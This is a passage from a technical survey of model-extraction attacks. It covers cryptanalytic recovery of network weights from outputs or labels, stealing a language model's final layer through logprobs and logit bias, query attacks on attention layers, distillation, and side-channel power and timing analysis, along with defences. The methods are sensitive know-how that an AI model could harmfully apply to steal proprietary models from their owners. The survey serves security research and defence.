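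Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two faults in how the original attack finds signatures. The first is a shortage of independent equations. Suppose that, near some critical point, two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second. Changing the input can vary the first layer's activations in only two independent ways, so the three second-layer activations can't all vary independently. The attacker then has two equations for the three weights that a third-layer neuron puts on them. Every additional layer is another possible bottleneck. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of critical points gave a system with a unique solution. The remedy is to keep all the possible solutions from each critical point and intersect the solution sets from pairs of points. This made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

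The other fault is that the attacker can mistake a neuron from a later layer for one in the target layer. If the layers in between have the same on/off pattern at two critical points, they act as the same linear map at both, and the later neuron's readings are consistent with each other, just as a target neuron's would be. Carlini and colleagues had thought this exceedingly unlikely. To filter out these later neurons, Liu and colleagues follow each bend across the input space. In the two-neuron network, the bends lie on straight lines such as 2u − v + 0.5 = 0. A bend caused by a later layer changes direction where it crosses a line belonging to an earlier neuron, so an unexplained change of direction means that the attacker hasn't yet recovered some neuron in between.

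They also combined the two sign methods, using the wiggle only for neurons where its result is high-confidence and solving equations for the rest. With these changes they ran the complete attack on three networks. Below, 784-8×8-1 means 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, and one output. An input counts as covered if the copy has every weight that can affect the output for that input.

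| Network | Hidden layers recovered | Inputs covered | Queries | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 784-8×8-1, handwritten digits | 8, with some weights missing | 75% | 296 million | 1.8 hours |
| 3072-8×8-10, small colour photographs | 8, with some weights missing | 73% | 933 million | 19.5 hours |
| 784-16×8-1, handwritten digits | 6, plus 12 of 16 neurons in the seventh | attack stopped | 592 million | over 8 hours |

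On roughly three quarters of inputs, the two completed copies matched their originals' outputs to within 0.003% and 0.04%. On the rest they could be wrong, even though the attack had recovered more than 99.6% of the weights that mattered in each network. That percentage is high because the first layer is the easiest to recover and holds most of the weights (98% in the photograph network). The errors came from a few missing weights in later layers. In the photograph network, a single weight in the fourth layer affected 23% of inputs.

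Some of these weights are missing because a neuron rarely switches. A neuron that is always on or always off in the region the attacker searches has no critical point there. This doesn't hurt the attack, because an always-off neuron contributes nothing and an always-on neuron is a linear function, which the attacker absorbs into the last layer. Neurons that are nearly always on are a problem, since the attacker may need a great many queries to find where they switch. The missing fourth-layer weight belonged to a neuron that was on for 98% of inputs.

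More queries don't always help. If every critical point of one neuron lies where an earlier neuron is off, the weight between them never affects a measurement, even though both neurons may be on elsewhere. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. Doubling the number of critical points for the 784-8×8-1 network recovered none of its eight unreachable weights and raised coverage by less than one percentage point.

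Errors also build up from layer to layer. When Liu and colleagues attacked each deep layer of the 784-16×8-1 network separately, with exact values supplied for the earlier layers, they recovered at least 93% of the weights that mattered in every layer. When the attack used its own results for the earlier layers instead, the figure fell to 76% in the seventh layer. The seventh layer's signatures were then too imprecise for the attack to determine their signs, so it could not continue.

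Wider layers reduce the confusion between layers but require more computation. In the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, 100,000 critical points produced 189 candidate neurons, of which only three belonged to other layers. But intersecting the solution sets becomes very slow at this width, and nobody has run the complete attack on a network this size.

### Unknown architectures and convolutional networks

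Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection for small networks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover the number of neurons in each layer by guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on and running part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is too high, the attacker recovers surplus neurons that aren't in the layer. No neuron in the next layer takes input from them, so their recovered weights are zero, and the number of zeros equals the number of surplus neurons. The attacker recognises the last hidden layer because each neuron there affects the output through a fixed weight, whereas the influence of an earlier neuron depends on which later neurons are on.

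In a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, this attack recovered the layout and all 55,050 weights in 44 minutes with about 8 million queries. The largest possible output error was about one part in 100 million. The network has about eight times as many weights as the 784-8×8-1 network, but the attack used far fewer queries because there are only two hidden layers. The deepest networks Shen and colleagues report had three hidden layers. In some tests on smaller networks, they gave the attack the correct signs, so those results are not complete attacks.

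Attackers can recover the layout of convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, in another way. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, called a kernel. In such a neuron's recovered signature, only the entries for its patch are nonzero. The patch size therefore gives the kernel size, the distance between neighbouring patches gives the step by which the kernel moves across the image, and the number of distinct sets of values gives the number of kernels. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, report that this method identified the convolutional architecture of every network they tested, from either raw outputs or labels.

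### When the service returns only a label

If a service returns only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", the attacker cannot measure a slope. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes, by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them. The boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off.

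Suppose the two-neuron network now answers "yes" when its output is above 3. Where only the first neuron is on, the boundary is the line 2u − v = 0.5. Where both are on, it is 4u − 9v = −0.5. The boundary bends where these lines meet, at (5/14, 3/14), because the second neuron switches there. An attacker with raw outputs could subtract the gradients (6, −3) and (4, −9) to get a multiple of (1, 3). Labels reveal the direction of each line but not the size of the gradient, so an attacker who sees only labels can't do this subtraction. They know one point where the second neuron switches but not its weights, and must find another bend caused by the same neuron. They can't find the first neuron from this boundary, because the output never reaches 3 where that neuron switches.

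The first label-only attack, published in 2024, took exponential time. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues proposed one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. In their demonstration, they read gradients and internal states directly from the target network. They also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, which they estimated would take weeks with a straightforward method. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, replaced the comparison used in this step with a faster one, cutting the estimated time for 2,000 bends from 847 hours to about a minute.

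They then used labels alone to recover both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s. This took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries, roughly 13 times as many queries as an earlier attack that used raw outputs. They didn't recover the fully connected layers that follow. On another network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each, they recovered signatures for the first two layers and for 26 of the 64 neurons in the third.

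Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. Earlier attackers determined each neuron's sign by walking along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and noting which direction reached a later neuron's switch sooner, since an active neuron disturbs later layers more. This takes 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron and many queries. Ito and colleagues instead reuse the boundary directions already measured at the bends. On the side where a neuron is on, its weights help determine the boundary direction, so the angle between the weights and that direction varies more from bend to bend than on the other side. With 50 bends per neuron, this method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in a network with five hidden layers of width 128.

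The complete attack worked on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. It recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never fire. The copies gave the same label as the original on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. The distilled copies that Jagielski and colleagues made of a different network matched its labels on only about two thirds of noise inputs.

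Researchers dispute whether label-only extraction is really polynomial. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2026), the same three researchers argued that the number of queries can grow exponentially with depth because the attack's assumptions become harder to satisfy. The shortage of equations that Liu and colleagues found with raw outputs follows the same pattern. A critical point gives a unique solution only if every earlier layer has enough active neurons, and the chance of that shrinks by a further factor with each layer. For neurons that are almost always on, Ito, Miura and Todo proposed recovering the missing weights later, from the bends in the next layer. That makes the attack more efficient, but it doesn't establish a polynomial bound for every network. If the standard assumptions of cryptography hold, no attack could achieve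 such a bound, because some networks are provably infeasible to learn from queries.

### Training a student network instead

In distillation, the attacker trains a student network on the target's outputs. This doesn't require bends or 64-bit arithmetic and works for any architecture the attacker can train, but it usually produces only a surrogate.

In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Simsek and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the target's weights by training several student networks to imitate it. They gave each student more neurons than the target and looked for incoming weights that recurred across students. A neuron that every student learns independently probably exists in the target, while the surplus neurons differ from one student to the next.

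Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, combined the two approaches by recovering as many signatures as they could, building a network around them, and training the remaining weights on the target's labels. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the copies agreed with the originals on 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs, which was better than distillation alone but far from equivalent. On two small networks trained on synthetic data, agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9%. All of these results relied on more than the target's outputs, because the extraction stage could also read its gradients, hidden activations and some of its weights.

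An experiment by Biswas and colleagues shows why high agreement is poor evidence of weight recovery. When they ran the sign search without access to the true weights, it got more signs wrong, yet the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals because later training compensated for the errors. Such a copy might be good enough for a competitor, but it is less useful to someone who wants to study the original's internal workings.

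### The gap between test networks and deployed models

The largest network above to undergo a complete attack, from queries to a working copy, has about 100,000 weights, compared with 8 billion in Llama 3 8B. Llama also uses a smooth activation function, SiLU, so its output has no sharp bends to find. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) extended the attack beyond ReLU in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, but language models also contain attention layers, and their users can send only text. Liu and colleagues let every input number range from −1,000 to 1,000 in their search, which an image service that accepts only valid pictures would not allow.

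Deployed models also tend to compute in lower precision. At the input (0, 0), the two-neuron network outputs 1.5. Raising u by 0.00001 should raise the output by 0.00006, which is easy to detect in 64-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit half precision, numbers near 1.5 are about 0.001 apart, so the output doesn't change and the attacker measures a slope of zero.

### Defences

An owner can create the same difficulty deliberately by rounding the outputs. Suppose the two-neuron network rounds its outputs to two decimal places. The true slope is 6, but increasing u from 0 to 0.001 changes the output from 1.50 to 1.51, which suggests a slope of 10. Increasing it from 0.001 to 0.002 leaves the output at 1.51, which suggests a slope of zero. An attacker who instead increases u from 0 to 0.5 sees the output rise from 1.50 to 4.50, which gives the correct slope of 6. Over that distance, rounding can shift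 the estimate by at most 0.02.

In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja used larger steps of this kind to recover models despite rounding. The method works only if the step crosses no other bend, so rounding should better protect networks with many neurons, because their bends lie closer together. Small networks can be recovered even when they return only the label, which is the most extreme form of rounding.

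Train to Defend (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) protects a network by training selected pairs of neurons to have similar weights. During training, the owner adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the weights of the two neurons in each pair. Kurian and Aysu reasoned that similar neurons would switch at nearly the same inputs, so an attacker measuring the jump at a bend would get an inseparable mixture of both neurons' weights. The defence adds no computation when the network runs, and the owner can apply it to the first layer alone, because the attack must recover that layer before it can continue. They reported that existing attacks did not recover their protected networks within a 48-hour limit.

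Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the attacks had instead failed when sorting their measurements by neuron. They examined nearly 1.6 million small steps around critical points in six protected digit-recognition networks. No step of about 0.00003 or less switched two first-layer neurons at once, so the measurements themselves were clean.

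The original sorting rule treats two signatures as coming from the same neuron if enough of their entries agree after rescaling. For networks with 784 inputs, ten matching entries are enough, even if the other 774 differ. Ordinary neurons rarely match by accident, but neurons trained to be similar often do. A single false match merges two groups, and in the protected networks that Wu and colleagues examined in detail, the rule had put all the first-layer neurons in one group.

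Their replacement finds the single scale that best fits one signature to the other across all their shared entries. It accepts the match only if the remaining difference is small and the biases agree at the same scale. This change raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors of at most two parts in ten million. Wu and colleagues recovered only the first layer's signatures, not the complete networks. But if the owner protected only the first layer, the defence wouldn't hinder the rest of the attack. Making the neurons exactly identical wouldn't help the owner either, because the attacker could reuse one signature for all of them.

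The owner can also limit queries, which these experiments left unrestricted. At 1,000 queries per second, the 2.1 billion label queries for LeNet-5's convolutional layers would take about 24 days, and at ten per second they would take more than six years. A limit on each account would slow the attack less if the attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

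## What the outputs of a language model reveal

Searching for bends doesn't work on a language model with smooth activation functions whose users can send only text. But the last layer has a weakness of its own, because it turns a short list of numbers into a very long one. For each next token, the layers below produce the last hidden activations, a list h of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

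logits = W h

In Llama 3 8B, W has 128,256 rows and only 4,096 columns. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of those columns, so at most 4,096 lists can be linearly independent, whatever the prompts.

### A vocabulary of five tokens

Take a model with five tokens and width two, and suppose three prompts produce the hidden activations (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
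| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The attacker sees only the logits. The column for prompt 3 is twice the column for prompt 1 minus the column for prompt 2, and the column for any further prompt would also be a linear combination of those two. The table of logits therefore has only two independent columns, so its rank is two, which equals the model's width.

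With real data, rounding makes these relationships only approximate, so the attacker uses a singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions in the table and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the table extends in that direction. Here the three singular values are about 10.3, 7.5 and 0. Rounding would make the last one slightly positive, but the sharp drop after the second would still show that the width is two.

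The attacker can also get a version of W from the logits by using the columns for prompts 1 and 2 as a five-by-two matrix, in which token A has the row (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). This matrix is WG, where G is an invertible matrix, unknown to the attacker, whose columns are the hidden activations (2, 1) and (1, 3). In these coordinates, the hidden activations for prompt 3 are (2, −1), and multiplying them by G gives the true values, (3, −1). The attacker therefore obtains the last hidden activations of every prompt, transformed by the same unknown matrix.

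These activations aren't enough to recover the layers below. Solving for a layer's weights requires both its inputs and its outputs, but the attacker sees only the last block's outputs, not the inputs it receives from the block before it. The unknown G also mixes the neurons together. In Llama 3 8B, the last layer holds about 525 million weights, or 6.5% of the total.

### Extracting logits from a commercial service

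In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) ran this attack on commercial models, which return log-probabilities, or logprobs, for a few of the most likely tokens instead of a full list of logits. A logprob is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so subtracting one token's logprob from another's gives the difference between their logits. The researchers got logprobs for unlisted tokens by using logit bias, an option that lets customers add a number to a token's logit to encourage or block that token.

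Suppose the five-token service returns only its two highest logprobs. For prompt 2, the most likely token is E, with a logit of 5. The attacker adds 10 to A's logit, which raises it from 1 to 11, and sees that A's logprob is now 6 above E's. Subtracting the added 10 shows that A's original logit is 4 below E's. A service that returns five logprobs reveals four such differences per query. An attacker who wants only the width needs slightly more than d prompts and d tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

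Hiding the logprobs makes the attack slower but doesn't stop it. The attacker can raise one token's bias until the service chooses it over the token it would otherwise have chosen, and the bias at which this happens equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the service lists five logprobs.

Carlini and colleagues first tested the rank method on six open models, using full logits. For five of them, its estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model's activations effectively vary in only 757 directions. The researchers then attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

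| Model | Width | Query cost to find the width | Query cost to extract W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues extracted W only from ada and babbage. After they chose the G that best aligned each copy with its original, the typical error in a weight was below 0.001.

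Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of logprobs from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would raise the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo has a similar number, or more if it activates only some of its weights for each token.

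Researchers have also proposed using the attack to audit providers. The lists of logits from one model all lie in the same d-dimensional space, which changes whenever W does. If a service's logits change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only the lower layers.

### After the interfaces changed

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. Carlini and colleagues had suggested refusing any query that uses both logit bias and logprobs, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. They also showed that an owner could disguise a model's width by adding random dimensions to the last layer, and used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no attack that would still work if logit bias were removed entirely, but customers use logit bias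 to control what a model writes.

Accounts conflict on what services expose today. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as offering both logit bias and the logprob of the most likely token, which is enough to calculate the logprob of any token. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) describe it similarly in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. But according to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, most commercial providers have withdrawn logit bias and return only the logprob of the token the model outputs.

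Even that narrower interface reveals the approximate width, though the attack is very expensive and recovers no weights. Ellis and colleagues send the same prompt many times and record the logprob of whichever token comes out. Their prompts are strings of emoji, Braille and other unusual characters, after which the model might produce almost anything. They keep the tokens that have appeared after every prompt in a large group, arrange the logprobs in a table and estimate its rank. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest budget they tried was too small to reveal the true width of 4,096. The median attack used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens.

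A service might instead keep logit bias but return only text. In exact arithmetic, this reveals the differences between logits but not their overall level, which doesn't affect the choice of token. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding reveals the level too. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 on one prompt and 29.875 and 27.875 on another. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second's, so the second should win narrowly on both prompts. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the gap between available numbers doubles at 32. On the first prompt, the second token's sum is just above 32 and rounds down to 32, creating a tie that the first token may win. On the other prompt, both sums are just below 32, where the gaps are small enough for the second token to keep its lead. The attacker can therefore use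 the choice of token to infer whether the sums have reached 32.

If the attacker knows the range in which the logits lie, at most 52 queries of this kind recover two logits exactly. Chen and Gong used only token choices to extract a small model's last layer, which has 512 rows and 64 columns, again up to an unknown G. The method works only if the service computes identical logits each time it receives the same prompt. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias removed the leak, but the differences between logits remain exposed.

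Narrowing down G has proved much harder. In nearly all current language models, a normalisation step before the last layer places the activations on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who could fit that ellipse to the outputs would know G except for a rotation or reflection. Finlayson and colleagues fitted it for a model with a million weights and a width of 64. The fitting time grows as the sixth power of the width, so a model of width 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. They call this infeasible in practice with known methods but can't rule out a faster one. If the weights are stored in only 4 or 8 bits, an attacker could in principle identify G completely, because very few choices of G would turn every recovered number into an allowed value. Carlini and colleagues point out that searching for such a G is NP-hard in general.

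Logits also carry information about the user's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest logits are enough to predict, better than chance, attributes the user's question did not ask about.

### Learning an attention layer from queries

The rank attack works only on the last layer. Two papers from 2026 prove that queries can also determine the weights of an attention layer, if the attacker can access that layer by itself and feed it any lists of numbers as tokens.

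*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) begins with a single head that returns one number. M again sets the attention weights, here only for attention from the last token. The head uses a list v to compute a value x·v for each token x, then returns the weighted average of these values. As before, M has no effect when the input is a single token, so d single-token queries reveal v.

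The attacker can recover M by sending sequences of two tokens. Suppose d is 2, the first entry of v is 2, and the attacker sends (2, 0) followed by (1, 0). The values of these tokens are 4 and 2, and their attention scores differ by the top-left entry of M. If the answer is 3.245, it lies 62.25% of the way from 2 to 4, so the first token's averaging weight is 0.6225. With two tokens, softmax makes this weight the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.6225, so the top-left entry of M is 0.5.

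Repeating this for every entry takes d² + d queries in total, one for each unknown. An attacker who could see the hidden activations would need only d + 1, because each query would return many numbers instead of one. The theorem fails if v is zero, because the answer is then always zero. In real models M usually has a low rank r, often 128 for a width of several thousand, and the number of queries then grows as rd instead of d².

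Small errors in the answers can cause large errors in M, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its extremes. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore scale the probes so that the averaging weights stay between about 0.38 and 0.62. The attack then works with slightly inaccurate answers if M isn't too large and no nonzero entry of v is too close to zero. The permitted error shrinks in proportion to the width.

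With several heads, the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. If two heads have the same M, only the sum of their v lists affects the output, so no set of queries can recover the two lists separately. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) merges such heads, discards any whose combined v is zero, and proves that the outputs then determine everything except the order of the heads.

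Their attack sends one altered token followed by m copies of another token, and subtracts the output for a single copy of that other token on its own. Each head contributes cr/(m + r) to the difference, where c and r depend on the head's weights and the tokens. With one head, for example, if the difference is 2 for one copy and 1.5 for two, then r is 2 and c is 3. With H heads, the attacker needs the differences for 1 to 2H copies to determine every c and r. Further queries with sums of tokens show which values belong to the same head. The complete attack takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries.

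Kim and Kim recovered every head in layers with up to eight heads and a width of 128, but they used outputs with 180 digits. When they rounded the outputs to ordinary 64-bit precision, the attack succeeded on 99 of 100 layers with two heads and a width of three, but on only one of 100 with four heads and none with eight. The theorem proves that exact outputs contain the information, but this algorithm can't extract it from 64-bit outputs except in the smallest cases.

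A deep model presents further obstacles. One attention layer in Llama 3 8B has 32 heads and a width of 4,096, for which the formula gives about 2.1 billion queries. The attacker would have to bypass the other 31 blocks to send those queries and read the answers. Under further conditions, both papers extend their results to an attention layer followed by a ReLU feed-forward part without biases, but not to a stack of such layers. Carlini and colleagues likewise saw no obvious way to extend the rank attack beyond one layer.

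### Copying the behaviour by distillation

An attacker who only wants a model that behaves like the original does not need to recover its weights. They can send prompts to the service, save the answers and train a student model to assign a higher probability to each token of those answers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that companies also use this technique legitimately to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one.

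Logprobs make each answer more informative. If the original gives a token a probability of 0.7, one logprob reveals this. Someone who saw only text would need about 2,100 samples from the same prompt to estimate the probability with a typical error of one percentage point. But a student can learn from plain text, because it learns from regularities across many prompts and doesn't need precise probabilities for any single one.

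The student learns how the original behaves on prompts like the ones the attacker sent. On other inputs it can behave quite differently, as the clothing classifiers copied by Jagielski and colleagues did on random noise. A student trained on a model's answers about programming might handle programming as well as the original but give quite different medical advice. The student also has its own weights and hidden activations.

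Some recent theory suggests that outputs contain enough information for a much closer copy. Golowich, Liu and Shetty built tables of logits for many combinations of prompts and responses, and found that the tables had a low approximate rank in a wide range of models (*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, 2025). The shape of the last layer doesn't guarantee a low rank, because each added token changes the hidden activations. They also generated a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

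*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) then proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any model with this property if it can query the logits. Being able to choose the queries matters because a low-rank model could, for example, report whether a secret selection of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones, with occasional random errors. There is no known polynomial-time method for learning the selection from random examples, but an attacker can find it easily by flipping one bit at a time and watching the logits. A polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow for a large commercial model.

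Hiding a model's weights can't prevent distillation, because the student learns from the model's answers and never uses the weights. Encryption, protected hardware and obfuscation all aim to leave those answers unchanged, so anyone allowed to use the model could still collect them and train a student.

Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing a layer is a greater threat than distillation. For most competitors, distillation is probably the better use of money. Ellis and colleagues typically needed 400 billion tokens for a rough estimate of one model's width. If an attacker used that many tokens for useful questions and answers instead, they would make a very large training set.

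The owner's remaining options are to make the answers less informative or to restrict who can collect them. Withholding logprobs slows the student's learning, and limits on each account make collecting answers more expensive. The owner can also look for suspicious patterns of use. The rank attack is easier to detect this way than distillation, because it uses thousands of meaningless prompts and systematic changes in logit bias, while a distiller can ask the same sort of questions as an ordinary customer.

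## Power, electromagnetic and timing measurements

An attacker who owns a device, such as a smart camera, can run its network as often as they like while recording how much power the chip draws, what radio waves it emits or how long each step takes. These measurements depend on the computation because a chip uses energy when its circuits switch, and both the program and the numbers it processes determine which circuits switch. Researchers call a recording of one run a trace. A single trace often reveals the sequence of operations and much of the architecture. The weights cause much smaller differences, so attackers need thousands or millions of traces to find them, and have recovered far less of the weights than of the architecture.

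### Recognising the architecture

An attacker can count the neurons in a network running on a simple chip by looking at a trace of the chip's electromagnetic emissions. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recorded these traces from two microcontrollers, the small processors that run household appliances and sensors. These chips compute one neuron at a time, and multiplications look different from activation functions in the trace. In the trace of a network with hidden layers of six, five and five neurons, all 16 were visible.

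Timing revealed which activation functions the network used. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. Tanh and sigmoid have similar averages, but tanh sometimes finished in 52 microseconds, while sigmoid never took less than 152.

The boundaries between layers were harder to see because every layer repeats the same operations. For each neuron, Batina and colleagues tested whether the measurements better fitted a neuron in the current layer, which would receive the same inputs as the neurons before it, or one in a new layer, which would receive those neurons' outputs.

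An attacker who rents space on the victim's server can't attach a probe, but the two may share a cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and times how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means the victim has used that part in the meantime. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes how Cache Telepathy, an attack from 2020, used such timings to follow a network's calls to a matrix-multiplication library. The pattern of calls gives the size of each matrix. If a convolutional layer receives 64 channels and its weight matrix measures 64 × 576, each kernel has 576 / 64 = 9 weights per channel and must be 3 × 3. For VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, the attack reduced 5.4 trillion possible architectures to 16. For the 50-layer ResNet-50, it left 512 out of about 6 ×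 10^46.

Encrypting a chip's external memory doesn't hide which addresses the chip uses. Hua, Zhang and Suh exploited this in a 2018 attack on a custom accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks quickly. The chip writes each layer's outputs to memory and reads them back for the next layer, so a write followed by a read at the same address marks a boundary between layers. Addresses that the chip only reads hold weights. The length of each block of addresses gives the size of the data, and each layer's running time rules out layouts that would need too much or too little arithmetic. For AlexNet, an eight-layer image network, the attack narrowed the possibilities to 24 layouts.

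Researchers have also attacked commercial accelerators. In Leaky DNN (2020), the attacker shared a graphics processor (GPU) with the victim, ran many small programs to slow the victim down, and recorded the delays each time the GPU switched between users. A neural network trained on such delays then labelled each layer. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the attack reconstructed two image networks, VGG-16 and ZFNet, "with high precision". They also describe attacks on a Xilinx accelerator, in which convolutions appeared as repeating peaks and running times suggested the kernel sizes. Counting the layers was harder than on a microcontroller because the accelerator runs many operations at once.

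These attacks don't have to recover the architecture perfectly, because an attacker left with 16 or 24 candidates can train each one or try the next stage of the attack on each.

### How correlation power analysis finds a weight

Codebreakers developed correlation power analysis to extract keys from encryption chips. When a new number replaces an old one in a chip's register, each bit that flips uses a little energy. To recover a neural network's weights, an attacker who knows the input can guess a weight, predict how many bits will flip, and check the prediction against the power readings.

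The second neuron of the two-neuron network has pre-activation u + 3v − 1. On a chip that stores whole numbers in binary, the register first holds u, then u + 3v, and finally u + 3v − 1. The attacker has already found that the weight on u is 1 and now wants the weight w on v. Adding wv changes the register from u to u + wv. For the input (5, 1), the attacker predicts that a weight of 3 would change the register from 5 to 8 (0101 to 1000 in binary), flipping three bits, while a weight of 2 would change it from 5 to 7 (0101 to 0111), flipping one.

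| Input (u, v) | Power reading | Flips if w = 1 | Flips if w = 2 | Flips if w = 3 | Flips if w = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 24 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (5, 1) | 31 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (6, 1) | 40 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 33 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Correlation with readings | | −0.90 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the readings, and 1 is a perfect match. The attacker keeps 3, the guess with the highest correlation. They don't need to know how much power one flip uses or how much the rest of the chip draws, because multiplying every reading by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the correlation.

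Once the attacker knows the weight on v, they can predict the next partial sum and search for the next weight. After recovering a whole layer, they calculate its activations and use them as the known inputs to the following layer, so they never need to observe an activation directly. However, one wrong weight can make the predictions for every later weight wrong.

The first weight in each sum is harder to identify because the register starts at zero, so the number of flips is just the number of ones in the product. Doubling a binary whole number only shifts its digits to the left, so weights of 3 and 6 produce the same number of flips for every input. Doubling a floating-point number changes only its exponent, which creates a similar ambiguity. Qaiss and colleagues compared the correct first weight with its closest competing candidate of this kind and found that the two predictions differed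 by at most one bit in at least 98% of cases. An attacker can avoid the ambiguity by guessing the first two weights together, but this makes the list of candidates much longer.

### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

Batina and colleagues introduced this method for stealing networks in an attack now known as CSI-NN. On the 8-bit chip, they used 1,000 traces per experiment and searched for weights in steps of 0.01. Another test searched only the leading binary digits and recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. The 32-bit chip needed about twice as many traces. They argued that networks could be easier targets than ciphers, because an attacker can use a nearly correct weight but not a nearly correct key.

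They also claimed that the effort grows linearly with the size of the network, since each weight needs its own search and the same traces can serve for every layer. This is reasonable for the number of searches, but the claim also assumes that weights deep in the network need no more traces than weights near the input. A network with three hidden layers of five or six neurons is too small to test that assumption.

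Finding all 32 bits of a weight takes more preparation. *Guess My Weight* first loaded 500 random networks onto the board and recorded 50,000 traces with known weights, to learn how the number of set bits affected the measurements. After that, 171 traces were enough to recover a single weight, 1.43, exactly in 99% of trials. Both stages used the same board. A thief would normally have to prepare on a second board of the same type, which may behave slightly differently.

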